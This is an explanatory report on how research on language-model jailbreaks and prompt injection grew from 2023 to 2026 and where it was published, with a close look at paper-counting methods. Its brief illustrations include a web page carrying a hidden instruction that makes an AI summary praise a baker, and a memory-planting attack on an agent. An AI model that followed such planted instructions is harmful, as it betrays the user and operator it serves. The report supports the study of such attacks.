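# Growth of jailbreak research and where it was published, 2023 to 2026

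## Jailbreaks, red teaming and how research papers are published

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Papers on jailbreaks have multiplied since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the research fields around them have grown too. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* counted 9 AI safety papers among the 2,701 that three leading machine learning conferences accepted in 2019, and 999 among the 11,979 that just two of those conferences accepted in 2026. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini kept a public list of papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered so that a model gets them wrong. His reading guide (Carlini, 2018) put the list at more than 1,000 papers as of November 2019. It had 13,697 entries by September 2025, when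 the updates stopped, according to Waseda University's *New pages*.

Neither is a count of jailbreak papers. AI safety includes a lot of work unrelated to jailbreaks, and Carlini's list goes back to years when hardly anyone attacked language models. Most numbers on the growth of this research have a similar mismatch, so interpreting them requires some knowledge of the terms and of how papers are published.

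### What the terms cover

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy and glossary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies a jailbreak as an attack by a model's own user, who wants to get round restrictions on its output. For example, if a company trains a homework chatbot to refuse to give away the answers in a puzzle book, a pupil who finds a wording that gets an answer out of it has found a jailbreak.

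Prompt injection hides instructions in material a model processes, and the model then follows them against its user's or operator's wishes. The victim is usually the user. For example, someone asks an assistant to summarise a web page containing a cake recipe. The page's owner has hidden a line telling AI models to praise the baker, and the summary does so.

Writers often confuse "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection". Vassilev and colleagues themselves use "prompt injection" more broadly, to cover both direct injection by the user, which overlaps with jailbreaking, and indirect injection through outside material. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI security, complained of people who say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. This confusion affects counts of papers by keyword. A search for "prompt injection" will return some jailbreak papers, which lowers its precision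 (the fraction of papers found that are on the subject). A search for "jailbreak" will miss papers that use the other term, which lowers its recall (the fraction of papers on the subject that the search finds).

Red teaming is trying to make a model misbehave to find its faults. The homework company might pay a dozen people to spend a week trying to get puzzle answers out of the chatbot before any pupil sees it. Red teamers look for jailbreaks, among other things, but the glossary's definition also covers faults that nobody foresaw and that can occur without an attacker.

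Adversarial examples are older than chatbots. A standard example is a photograph of a cat, altered too slightly for a person to notice, that a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories) labels as guacamole. Adversarial robustness is how well a model works when someone chooses inputs to make it fail, and the field that studies this has the same name. A classifier that labels 95 of 100 cat photographs correctly, and 60 after someone has altered them, is more robust than one that drops to 10.

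A jailbreak is an adversarial example under the US glossary's definition, which covers misbehaviour as well as misclassification. But Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, an essay critical of the field's progress, point out a difference. An image classifier should label some pictures "guacamole" and not others, whereas a model should never produce the output a jailbreak aims for, whatever the input. People who count papers also divide these topics differently. The classification in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* has separate headings for adversarial robustness (298 papers over all years), red teaming (286) and safeguards (199), and a jailbreak paper could plausibly fall under any of them.

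### The field in 2022

Before ChatGPT, most research on adversarial robustness dealt with images. Early targets included spam filters, as Rando and colleagues recount, but image classifiers took over from about 2013, and the typical paper in 2022 still concerned small changes to an image that fool a classifier. Researchers had settled on fixed limits for those changes. In one common version, each pixel's colour values range from 0 to 1, and the attacker may change each value by at most 8/255, or about 3% of its range. An attack succeeds if the label goes from right to wrong, and researchers score a defence by the percentage of test images that the classifier still labels correctly. Images suited this work because their colour values vary smoothly, and Vassilev and colleagues note that standard optimisation methods apply to them directly. Carlini's reading guide covers attacks, defences, ways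 to detect altered images, attacks that carry over from one model to another, physical objects that fool cameras, and mathematical proofs that no change within the limit can flip a label. Other researchers studied corrupted training data and the leakage of private data from models. Rando and colleagues consider even the image problem largely unsolved, and write that the field has since shifted to language models, where attackers face no such limit on what they may type.

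### How a paper gets published

Most papers in this area appear first as preprints on arXiv, a public website where researchers post their work. Moderators check that a submission is a scholarly paper on a suitable subject, but nobody reviews whether its claims are correct. The paper usually goes online within days. Researchers can replace it later with a revised version, and arXiv keeps the original date.

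Many authors then take the work to a workshop, a short meeting on a narrow subject that runs alongside a large conference. ICLR's *Downloads 2026* (2026) lists 40 events, nearly all of them workshops, on subjects from remote sensing to the safety and security of AI agents. Workshop reviewing is light. Many workshops are non-archival, so their papers do not count as formally published and authors can still submit the same work to a conference afterwards.

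In computer science, the papers that count most for a career are usually main-track papers, which have passed peer review and appear in a conference's own proceedings. A few reviewers score each submission, the authors reply, and the organisers decide. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that ICLR, a machine learning conference, accepted between 26% and 33% of its submissions each year from 2017 to 2025. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) reports that the number of papers reviewed rose from 4,833 for the 2023 conference to 40,458 for the 2027 one. Reviewing for the 2027 conference took place in autumn 2026, so a paper labelled "ICLR 2027" dates from 2026 or earlier. The same study simulated the 2027 selection twice with different reviewers, and only 47% of the accepted papers were the same both times. This randomness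 probably has little effect on a count of several hundred papers, but it does affect when papers are published, because authors often revise a rejected paper and submit it to the next conference some months later.

Journals are usually the slowest way to publish, and machine learning researchers rely on them less than most scientists do. Some authors use them for long surveys or extended versions of conference papers.

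The conferences that matter here fall into three families:

- Machine learning: the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS).
- Language processing: the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the meeting of its chapter for the Americas (NAACL), and Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP).
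- Security: the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, the USENIX Security Symposium, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS).

Work on jailbreaks and the weaknesses of safety training appears in all of these conference families. The reference list of *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), a paper on fragile safety training, includes such work from ICLR, ICML, ACL, USENIX Security and NDSS. The families differ greatly in size. According to main-track figures collected in *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), the three machine learning conferences together accepted 3,669 papers in 2020 and 12,319 in 2025, while ACL and EMNLP went from 1,529 to 3,505 papers. A subject can therefore have far more papers at the machine learning conferences but make up a larger share of the programme at ACL.

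No single source includes every paper. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* leaves out preprints and workshop papers, and describes this as an important limitation because so much safety work appears there. arXiv is also incomplete. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* looked up 36,113 ICLR submissions in Semantic Scholar, a search engine that indexes arXiv, and found 77.1% of them. The missing ones were mostly rejected papers that their authors had never posted on arXiv.

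### One paper, three entries

A well-known jailbreak paper shows how far apart preprint and proceedings dates can be. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) posted *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* on arXiv on 12 October 2023. It appeared at the NeurIPS workshop R0-FoMo that December, and they revised the preprint on 18 July 2024. The proceedings version came out at SaTML 2025, a smaller meeting outside the three families, held on 9–11 April 2025 (dblp, *Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML)*). That was almost exactly 18 months after the preprint.

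This work falls in 2023 in a count of preprints and in 2025 in a count of proceedings. A count of the ten large conferences omits it, and anyone who adds up preprints, workshop papers and proceedings counts it three times. Reference lists from the same year also cite different versions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, cites the 2025 proceedings version, while Rando and colleagues cite the 2023 preprint. Their own essay also began as a preprint, posted to arXiv in February 2025, and then appeared in the proceedings of ICML 2026.

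Duplicates can be hard to remove because a paper's title and abstract may change between versions. Matching by title would work for the paper by Chao and colleagues, which kept its title throughout. But *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* reports that the full text of 45 ICML papers could not be retrieved because their titles had changed too much between submission and final version. The workshop abstract of the Chao paper contains the words "red teaming" and the arXiv abstract does not, so a search for that phrase in abstracts finds only the workshop version.

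The delay itself need not distort a growth rate. If a subject has 100, 200 and 400 preprints in three successive years, and a quarter of each year's preprints reach a conference one year later, the conference totals are 25, 50 and 100, which is the same doubling a year late. But comparing the two sources within a single year gives a misleading acceptance rate. In the third year there are 400 preprints and 50 conference papers, which suggests that one preprint in eight is accepted, when the true figure is one in four.

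### Counts and shares

A subject's share is the number of papers on it divided by the number of all papers published in the same place and period. If a conference accepts 1,000 papers, 50 of them on jailbreaks, and two years later accepts 2,000, 100 of them on jailbreaks, the count has doubled but the share is still 5%, because the conference has also doubled in size. In general, the growth factor of a share equals the growth factor of the count divided by that of the total.

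The number of new computer science papers on arXiv grew by about 9.5% a year in 2020–2022 and by 25.2% a year in 2023–2025, according to *KnowMe Paper Radar* (2026). At the later rate, the yearly number nearly doubles in three years, so the number of papers on a subject must also nearly double for it to keep the same share.

The number of AI safety papers at these conferences rose 111-fold, from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026. The total number of papers rose about 4.4-fold, so the share on AI safety rose 25-fold, from 0.3% to 8.3%. The count is useful for judging how much there is to read, but the share is a better measure of whether researchers have moved towards the subject.

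The share of papers about safety still depends on how safety is defined. *Brainrot* (2026) counts about 600 safety papers at the main machine learning and language-processing conferences in 2022, or 9% of the total, and more than 2,000 in 2025, or 12%. The number of safety papers more than tripled, but their share rose by only a third. In *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, the share rose sixfold over the same years, from 1.0% to 6.1%. The conferences differ slightly, but most of the gap probably comes from the definition of safety. A narrow definition starts from a very small share, so its growth looks much steeper.

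## Counts from arXiv and citation databases

The simplest way to count papers on a subject is to search a database for words they are likely to contain. A search picks up preprints, workshop papers and articles in small journals, which studies of conference proceedings leave out, and other people can repeat it. But the count depends heavily on the database, the search words, and whether anyone reads the results. For the two years after ChatGPT's release, *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly 50,000 papers on the safety of language models, yet its own collection has only 258 on jailbreaks.

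### How a keyword count works

Counting papers starts with choosing a database and search terms. Singh and Gupta (2026), for example, give their full query in *Security Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*. They searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large indexes of mostly peer-reviewed work, for papers from 2021 to 2025 that contained a term for language models, one of eight attack terms (including "jailbreak", "prompt injection" and "data leakage"), and either "security" or a form of "vulnerability". They also tried broader terms, but these returned too many papers unrelated to attacks on language models.

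The next step is to search the papers, usually by title and abstract. Searching the full text would find more papers, but many of the additional ones would mention jailbreaks only in an introduction or a survey of related work. Partly for this reason, Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) used only titles and abstracts in *LLLMs*, a study of research on the limitations of language models.

The third step is to remove duplicates. The two databases Singh and Gupta searched returned a total of 475 records. Software that compared titles, authors and DOIs (permanent identifiers for publications) found 65 duplicates, which left 410 papers.

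Finally, search results need to be read so that irrelevant papers can be removed. Singh and Gupta skipped this step, and they acknowledge that their 410 papers may include some that mention attacks without being about them. Chu and colleagues screened the results of their search for benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models or methods, on jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination (when a model produces plausible but false statements). They found 39 papers using searches such as "large language model jailbreak benchmark" and kept 31 after reading them. They removed surveys, papers that only used someone else's benchmark, and papers from unrelated fields, such as work on the "iOS jailbreak", which removes Apple's restrictions from an iPhone.

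The precision of that search was therefore 31 out of 39, or 79%. Recall is harder to measure, because nobody has a list of the papers that a search missed. Chu and colleagues ran their terms through both Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar. Each search returned 37 papers, and 35 of them were the same. This overlap suggests that neither database missed many papers matching the terms, but both searches could still have missed a benchmark described as a "testbed". So the team also searched for "testbed" and "challenge set", and found nothing new that qualified.

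Chu and colleagues next searched for ordinary research papers on the same three subjects, to compare with the benchmarks. Semantic Scholar returned about 37,100 papers for hallucination alone, most of which mentioned it only as background. Reading every abstract would have taken more than 1,200 hours at two minutes each, so they gave up on keyword searches for this part of the work and took papers from reading lists instead.

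Kostikova and colleagues had a similar problem with a larger collection. They started from almost 250,000 papers and kept the 64,110 that contained at least one of 90 keywords. They then used Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, to rate each abstract from 0 to 5 for how much it discussed the limitations of language models. It gave 12,277 abstracts (19%) a 0, meaning that they did not mention language models. Some of these were probably included because the keyword list had phrases such as "commonsense reasoning", which also appear in other research. Some of Llama's ratings were wrong, but people who read a sample of 445 abstracts put 14% of them in the same group. Keyword matching was therefore wrong for roughly one paper in six, even on the simple question of whether the paper mentions language models.

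These errors distort a growth rate only if the error rates change over time. If a search always finds half the relevant papers, and a fifth of its results are always irrelevant, the number of results grows at the same rate as the number of relevant papers. But the share of results that mention a term only in passing is likely to change. Suppose a search for "jailbreak" returns 100 papers one year, 80 of them about jailbreaks and 20 that mention the word in passing. The next year there are 160 papers about jailbreaks, but language models have become so popular that 140 other papers mention the word. The search returns 300 papers, three times as many as before, although research on jailbreaks has only doubled.

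Changes in vocabulary can make growth look faster or slower than it was. GCG, a well-known attack from 2023, adds an automatically generated string of characters to a request. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) reports 29 names for it across 376 papers. A search for its usual name would miss some of those papers, and more of them in years when other names were popular.

### Why 258 and 50,000 can both be right

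The larger total comes from Semantic Scholar, which indexes more than 200 million publications from all fields of science. Chu and colleagues report that over 250,000 new papers on language models appeared within two years of ChatGPT's launch, nearly 50,000 of them about safety. Safety covers far more than jailbreaks, and the hallucination search shows that a search of a database this large can easily return tens of thousands of loosely related papers.

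The smaller total comes from people reading. After abandoning keywords, the team went through four reading lists on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and documents. They kept papers on the three subjects and left out surveys. This produced 382 papers in addition to the 31 benchmarks, all published between 30 November 2022 and 1 November 2024:

| Subject | Benchmarks | Other papers | Total |
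|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 246 | 258 |
| Hallucination | 13 | 103 | 116 |
| Prompt injection | 6 | 33 | 39 |

(Chu and colleagues wanted these papers for a study of the quality of researchers' code, so a complete count was never the aim.)

The count of 258 is best treated as a minimum. All of those papers are about jailbreaks, but the lists' maintainers add only what they notice and think worth reading, and nobody knows how much they leave out. Comparisons between topics are also unreliable. The table has fewer than half as many papers on hallucination as on jailbreaks, although the keyword search for hallucination returned 37,100 results. The lists specialise in language-model safety, and their maintainers may follow jailbreaks more closely.

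The 50,000 looks high even for safety as a whole. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, trained a machine learning model to recognise articles on AI safety and applied it to a collection of hundreds of millions of articles. Its definition of safety is deliberately very broad and includes security and related concerns, but ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* puts the total at only about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. ETO's later figures by country imply roughly 56,000 for 2019 to 2024. These totals cover every kind of AI, so it would be surprising if language models alone had produced nearly 50,000 safety papers in under two years. ETO leaves out articles without an English title and abstract, which may explain part of the gap, but a larger part is probably due to papers in the 50,000 that mention safety only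 in passing.

Kostikova and colleagues' data support the same conclusion. Their keyword search of four arXiv categories (computation and language, machine learning, artificial intelligence, and computer vision) matched about 41,000 papers from 2023 and 2024 combined, including false matches. That is fewer papers on all language model topics than Chu and colleagues report on safety alone. Semantic Scholar also covers medicine, law, education and other fields where people write about chatbots, so its totals describe a much wider literature than the one jailbreak researchers read.

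### Safety research by country

ETO also counts safety articles by the country of their authors' organisations. These are the five countries with the most articles from 2019 to 2024:

| Country | Articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Share of all safety articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 21% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 12% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 4% |
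| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 4% |

China's yearly output rose nearly fivefold and India's almost sixteenfold, while American output rose by two thirds. The American figure may be too low. In the Observatory's earlier release, 30% of about 45,000 articles had American authors, or some 13,500. The later table has fewer American articles, although it covers a more recent six years in a growing field. A change in the underlying data seems more likely than a real decline.

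Some articles lack information about where their authors work. If such articles have become more common, growth by country will look slower than it was. This could also help explain why safety research grew by 312% worldwide from 2018 to 2023, while eight of the ten leading countries in the later table grew by less than 180%. These figures cover safety in the broadest sense, and the distribution of jailbreak research between countries could be quite different.

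### How many jailbreak papers are there?

There appears to be no published yearly or monthly count of arXiv papers with "jailbreak" in the title or abstract for 2022 to 2026. Making one should be fairly easy, because arXiv's public interface accepts searches by word and date. Contaldi (2026) used it to count monthly submissions in whole categories. Someone would still need to check a sample of the results for papers that mention jailbreaks only in passing.

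The closest substitute is the collection of 932 arXiv papers that Iyer and colleagues studied. The papers date from January 2023 to the first half of 2026 and come from a database of attacks on language models maintained by Promptfoo, a maker of testing software. Iyer and colleagues used a language model to list the attacks named in each paper. At least one jailbreaking attack appeared in 712 papers and at least one prompt injection attack in 192, and a paper could belong to both groups. In a check against 85 attacks that were in the papers, the model found 76 and listed none that were absent.

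Promptfoo's count of 712 covers a longer period than Chu and colleagues' 258 and, unlike theirs, would include a paper that tests a new defence against an old jailbreak. But Promptfoo does not publish its rules for including papers, which is also the main weakness of a reading list.

Kostikova and colleagues used Llama to screen arXiv papers from January 2022 to March 2025, rather than relying on a reading list, and classified 12,261 as discussing the limitations of language models in some depth. They sorted these by topic using two methods. One assigned 15.9% of the papers, or about 1,950, to security, which included jailbreaks, adversarial prompts and backdoors (hidden behaviour planted during training). The other treated privacy as a separate topic, and security's share was mostly around 9% to 11%, or about 1,100 to 1,350 papers.

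Some of these are not jailbreak papers, but the study also missed any jailbreak paper that appeared only in arXiv's cryptography and security category, which it did not collect from. Given the 258 papers found by hand, arXiv probably had between several hundred and 2,000 jailbreak papers by early 2025.

Research on prompt injection seems to be catching up with research on jailbreaks. Chu and colleagues' set, which ends in 2024, has 6.6 jailbreak papers for each one on prompt injection, while Iyer and colleagues' collection, which runs to 2026, has 3.7. The two studies chose papers differently, so this comparison alone proves little, but Iyer and colleagues also report a shift within their own collection. Between the second half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, attacks that get round a model's safety training fell from 92% to 74% of the distinct attacks in the literature. Attacks that take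 control of a system or its tools rose from 5% to 16%, and most of the known ways of planting instructions in outside material have this aim. A count that relies on the word "jailbreak" will therefore understate the recent growth of research on attacks as a whole.

### Growth rates from small collections

Two other studies give figures for growth, but both sets of figures need cautious interpretation. Yao, Duan and colleagues (2023) used Google Scholar to collect 281 papers for *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* and counted them by month. Only 82 dated from before 2023. The monthly count rose through 2023 to a peak of 38 in October.

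Only 144 of the 281 papers deal with weaknesses in language models. Another 83 use language models to improve security or privacy, for instance by finding bugs in software, and 54 study how attackers could use them against people or computers. The monthly curve therefore shows the arrival of language models in security research generally. Yao and colleagues state that October's 38 papers made up 15.97% of the collection, but 38 is 13.5% of 281. Their percentage would fit a collection of 238, so they may have calculated it before adding the last papers. The survey came out in 2023, so October may be the peak only because the search stopped soon afterwards.

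Singh and Gupta report average growth of 114.07% a year for their 410 papers. An average of this type uses only the counts for the first and last years. At that rate, output multiplies by 21 in four years, so the figure would fit a collection with one paper from 2022 and 21 from 2026. Singh and Gupta say that they found few papers from 2022 and kept a small number dated 2026 because the databases had indexed them early. If they calculated the average from 2022 to 2026, it leaves out 2024 and 2025, when most of the papers appeared, and one more paper from 2022 would have cut the rate to about 80%.

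Their collection supports the simpler conclusion that nearly all of this literature is recent. They found no papers from 2021, and the average age of a paper was about four months. But the collection covers only a small part of the literature. Scopus and Web of Science leave out work that exists only on arXiv, and only 10 of the 410 papers are from NeurIPS.

### Growth compared with the rest of arXiv

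Some of the increase in jailbreak papers reflects the growth of research in general. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, a post on arXiv's blog, reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September count roughly doubled over the first eight years and again over the next two.

Boboris attributes part of the recent rise to AI tools that speed up research. On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two new papers a month, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation and decides what to expect of authors who use such tools. Submissions still reached 42,152 that month, another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Because the cap is per submitter, co-authors can presumably take turns, so it may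 not change the counts much in a field where most papers have several authors.

Growth has also shifted towards fields outside computer science. An AI agent gathered and analysed arXiv's data under Contaldi's direction. It found that from January 2022 to November 2025, the number of papers without a computer science label grew by 8% a year, close to arXiv's historical growth rate as a whole. Computer science grew by 24% a year, and within it artificial intelligence grew by 47% and computation and language by 44%. Other fields then began to grow much faster. In the first nine months of 2026, submissions in mathematics were 44% higher than a year earlier, while those in computation and language were up 19%.

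The total for all of arXiv is therefore a poor baseline for 2026. Jailbreak papers could lose share because mathematicians are posting more, even if interest in jailbreaks hasn't changed. The number of papers on language models is a better comparison, because the researchers who write them could most easily have worked on jailbreaks instead.

Kostikova and colleagues' figures give an estimate of how much jailbreak research grew from 2022 to 2023, if their security topic stands in for jailbreaks. Papers in their four arXiv categories rose from 52,642 to 66,179, a factor of 1.26. Papers that matched their language-model keywords rose from 5,726 to 13,361, a factor of 2.33. Security's share of language-model papers rose by 163%, a factor of 2.63, so the number of security papers grew by a factor of about 6.1 (2.33 × 2.63).

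Dividing by the growth of the arXiv categories leaves a factor of 4.9. Dividing instead by the growth of language-model papers leaves 2.6. (Dividing by both would be a mistake, because the number of language-model papers already reflects arXiv's growth.) The whole increase breaks down like this:

6.1 ≈ 1.26 × 1.86 × 2.63

On a logarithmic scale, where the contributions add up, the growth of the arXiv categories accounts for 13% of the increase in 2023, the shift within them towards language models for 34%, and the shift of attention within language-model research towards security for 53%. These shares are approximate because the keyword counts include false matches and there were few security papers in 2022.

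This shift was part of a much broader increase in research on the limitations of language models. The share of language-model papers on hallucination rose even faster in 2023, by 223%, and the share on failures to align models with human values doubled. Among papers on limitations, security's share rose only from around 9% in 2022 to 11% by early 2025. That increase was statistically significant on arXiv but not in the conference papers that Kostikova and colleagues examined separately.

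Language-model research kept growing after that, to 27,700 arXiv papers in 2024, 4.8 times as many as in 2022.

For 2024 to 2026, there are no comparable figures for jailbreaks or for language-model papers, but Contaldi's data show how much the choice of yardstick matters. Suppose that a search found 300 jailbreak papers from January to September 2024 and 900 from the same months of 2026. The table shows what would remain of that threefold increase:

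| Compared with | Growth of the comparison group | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| All of arXiv | 1.52 | 2.0 |
| Computer science | 1.65 | 1.8 |
| Artificial intelligence category | 2.00 | 1.5 |
| Computation and language category | 1.44 | 2.1 |

Total arXiv submissions grew by a factor of only 1.52 in this comparison, although September submissions doubled, because much of the increase came late in the period. Adjusting for arXiv's growth using only the two Septembers would leave a factor of 1.5 instead of 2.0.

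The computation and language category is probably the closest proxy for language-model research, since around 80% of its papers concerned language models by early 2025. But language-model papers were also becoming more common in other categories, so the field as a whole probably grew by a factor of more than 1.44. If so, the threefold increase in jailbreak papers would amount to less than a 2.1-fold increase relative to language-model research. If jailbreak papers had only doubled over these two years, they would only have kept pace with the artificial intelligence category.

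## The language-model share of adversarial robustness papers

Jailbreak research is part of adversarial robustness, a field that dealt mostly with images until ChatGPT appeared. The share of the field's papers that concern language models is therefore another measure of how much jailbreak research has grown. The most useful source is the list of adversarial example papers that Nicholas Carlini kept until 2025 and that Waseda University in Tokyo has continued. Judging by their titles, about 46% of the listed papers from August 2026 were about language models or systems built on them, up from 38% in October 2025. The true share is probably higher, because the software that selects the papers was trained on older research.

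### Carlini's list

*Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of adversarial machine learning, dates the field's first important work to 2004 and reports more than 150 arXiv papers in the two years before its publication, or about six a month. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Carlini, 2019), a USENIX conference talk, puts the total at over 1,000 papers by August 2019, growing by more than one a day.

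Carlini's list had lenient criteria for inclusion. Lorenz (2024), who modelled a similar list on it, uses much the same criteria. A paper qualifies if it is mainly about adversarial examples or uses them extensively, regardless of its quality or whether it has passed peer review. Lorenz warns that there are too many papers to be sure of including every one.

This test doesn't restrict the list to images. A paper that uses optimisation to find a string of characters that jailbreaks a chatbot would clearly qualify. A paper about jailbreaking a chatbot through role-play is harder to place, because some researchers would call the prompt an adversarial example and others wouldn't. The number of jailbreak papers on the list depended partly on such judgements.

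The list's final total was 13,697 entries. It grew by an average of roughly 170 papers a month from August 2019, compared with a little over 30 a month at the start of that period.

A separate search produced a similar total. For *AutoAdvExBench*, which tests whether language models can break published defences against adversarial examples, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) needed a large collection of defences. They started with 612,495 arXiv papers from the previous ten years. A simple word-based classifier reduced these to just over 10,000 (about 1.6%) that might be about adversarial examples, and OpenAI's GPT-4o then picked out 1,652 that might be about defences. After further checks by hand, the team managed to run the code of only 46. They chose image defences because there were so many of them.

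### How the continuation selects papers

Waseda University collects new papers from arXiv and scores each one with a classifier trained on Carlini's entries. Its public page includes every paper that scores at least 40%. That page listed 2,806 papers from 15 September 2025 to 1 September 2026, or about 240 a month.

The classifier combines two standard techniques. The first, TF-IDF, turns a text into numbers by giving each word a value that depends on how often it occurs in that text and how rare it is elsewhere. In its simplest form, the value is

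(times the word occurs in the text) × ln(number of texts ÷ number of texts containing the word)

If 8,000 of 10,000 abstracts contain "model" and 200 contain "perturbation", then in an abstract that uses each word twice, "model" has a value of about 0.4 and "perturbation" about 7.8. Common words therefore have little effect, while a rare word can strongly indicate the subject.

The second technique, logistic regression, turns these values into a probability. During training, the computer gives each word a weight, positive if the word is typical of papers on Carlini's list and negative if it is typical of other papers. To score a new paper, the computer multiplies each word's value by its weight and adds the results to a constant. If the total is z, the probability is 1/(1 + e^−z). A total of 3 gives 95%, 0 gives 50%, and −0.4 gives 40%, which is just enough for the paper to appear on the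 page.

Waseda reports that the classifier has an AUC of 0.998 on papers held out of training. The AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen paper from Carlini's list higher than a randomly chosen paper from outside it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. At 0.998, the classifier ranks about 2 in 1,000 such pairs wrongly.

### Sorting the titles

The Waseda page lists titles, authors and scores, but not what kind of model each paper is about. The counts below are this report's own and are based only on titles. They cover all 289 titles from October 2025, the first full month of the continuation, and all 226 from August 2026, the latest.

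Each title goes into one group, according to the system that the researchers attack or defend:

- Image and other non-language models: image classifiers, object detectors, malware and network-intrusion detectors, speech recognition, graph networks, image generators, and theory that applies to such models. Text classifiers also go here unless the title mentions a language model.
- Text-only language models: chatbots, reasoning models, code models, and any jailbreak or prompt injection for which the title mentions no other target.
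- Vision-language and robot models: models that combine text with images or sound, and robots that such models control.
- Retrieval systems and agents: models that look up documents before they answer, and models that use tools, browse the web or work in teams.
- Unclear: titles that give too little information, or that have nothing to do with attacks on machine learning.

A paper counts as non-language if its title uses the field's traditional terms, such as "adversarial training" or "transferable attack", and mentions no particular model. Some of these papers are probably about language models, so this rule makes the language-model share slightly too low.

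| Target | October 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Image and other non-language models | 169 (58%) | 114 (50%) |
| Text-only language models | 63 (22%) | 41 (18%) |
| Vision-language and robot models | 25 (9%) | 22 (10%) |
| Retrieval systems and agents | 21 (7%) | 40 (18%) |
| Unclear | 11 (4%) | 9 (4%) |
| Total | 289 | 226 |

The three groups that involve language models total 109 papers (38%) in October and 103 (46%) in August. If the two months were random samples, a difference this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so it is suggestive but not conclusive. Work on retrieval systems and agents grew far too much for chance to be a good explanation.

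These percentages depend on which models count as language models. CLIP, which matches images with captions, arguably isn't one. Leaving out the whole vision-language and robot group lowers the share to 29% in October and 36% in August. Six of August's non-language titles are about software that classifies text, such as detectors of scam messages or AI-generated writing, and counting them as language-model papers raises August's share to 48%.

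The number of papers with "jailbreak" or a related word in the title fell from 27 in October to 12 in August, while the number with "prompt injection" rose from 8 to 11. This fits the shift towards attacks on systems and tools that Iyer and colleagues found in their collection. The language-model share of the field can therefore rise even as fewer papers are labelled as jailbreak research.

Before ChatGPT, the language-model share was certainly much lower. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) covers more than 400 papers that appeared over three years at six leading computer vision and machine learning venues. Even at the machine learning venues, which accept work on any kind of model, most papers on attacks and defences tested visual models. Because the survey is about vision, it can't give a percentage for language models, but it does indicate that a typical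 paper was about vision.

### The effect of the cutoff

Within each month, the Waseda page lists the papers with the highest scores first, and reading only the top of the page gives the impression that little has changed since 2021. The first title for August is about attacks on federated learning, where several parties train a model without pooling their data. Most of the next 20 are about topics such as object detectors, malware and image compression. October's first seven titles are about non-language models, and the eighth is about CLIP.

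Jailbreak titles are mostly further down. All 12 from August score between 41% and 89%. A stricter cutoff therefore removes language-model papers faster than the rest:

| Minimum score | October 2025: titles | Language-model share | August 2026: titles | Language-model share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 289 | 38% | 226 | 46% |
| 60% | 195 | 33% | 129 | 39% |
| 80% | 126 | 24% | 77 | 35% |

The share of papers about language models rises between the two months whichever cutoff one uses, but its size depends heavily on the cutoff. In August, it is a bit over a third with a cutoff of 80% and nearly half with Waseda's cutoff.

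No cutoff is obviously correct, because a higher one excludes more relevant papers and a lower one includes more that have little to do with the subject. October's list includes a paper on ResNet, a standard design for image classifiers (44%), and one on password security (41%). August's list ends with a paper on the mathematics of a military allocation game (40%).

Another option is to count each paper in proportion to its score, so that a paper scoring 50% counts as half a paper. If the scores are accurate probabilities, about 152 of August's 226 papers would meet Carlini's standard, and 43% of those would be about language models. In August, language models account for 35% of titles scoring at least 80%, 44% of those scoring 60% to 79%, and 55% of those scoring 40% to 59%. This pattern suggests that they would also be common among papers scoring below 40%, which the weighted count still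 leaves out.

### Why the classifier may miss newer work

A word absent from the training data can't raise a paper's score because it has no weight. Carlini's list stopped in September 2025, and most of its entries were probably several years older. A paper on a newer kind of attack gets a high score only if it also uses enough of the older vocabulary.

The August scores seem consistent with this. Of the 114 titles about non-language models, 44% score at least 80%, compared with 27% of titles about text-only language models and 8% (3 of 40) of titles about retrieval systems and agents. All three are about retrieval. The highest-scoring agent paper, at 79%, describes an attack that plants false memories in an agent called OpenClaw. Four titles about "skills", which are packages of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task, score 53%, 53%, 48% and 42%. If the classifier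 had scored them slightly lower, none would have appeared on the page.

Vision-language and robot models are an exception, with 13 of their 22 titles scoring at least 80%. Many of these papers apply the old method, making small changes to an image, to a new kind of model. The score therefore seems to depend on whether a paper describes its attack in familiar terms rather than on how recent the model is.

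The AUC of 0.998 doesn't rule any of this out. The held-out papers presumably came from the same years as the training papers, so they used the same vocabulary. A test on papers from before September 2025 can't measure how well the classifier handles terms that became common in 2026.

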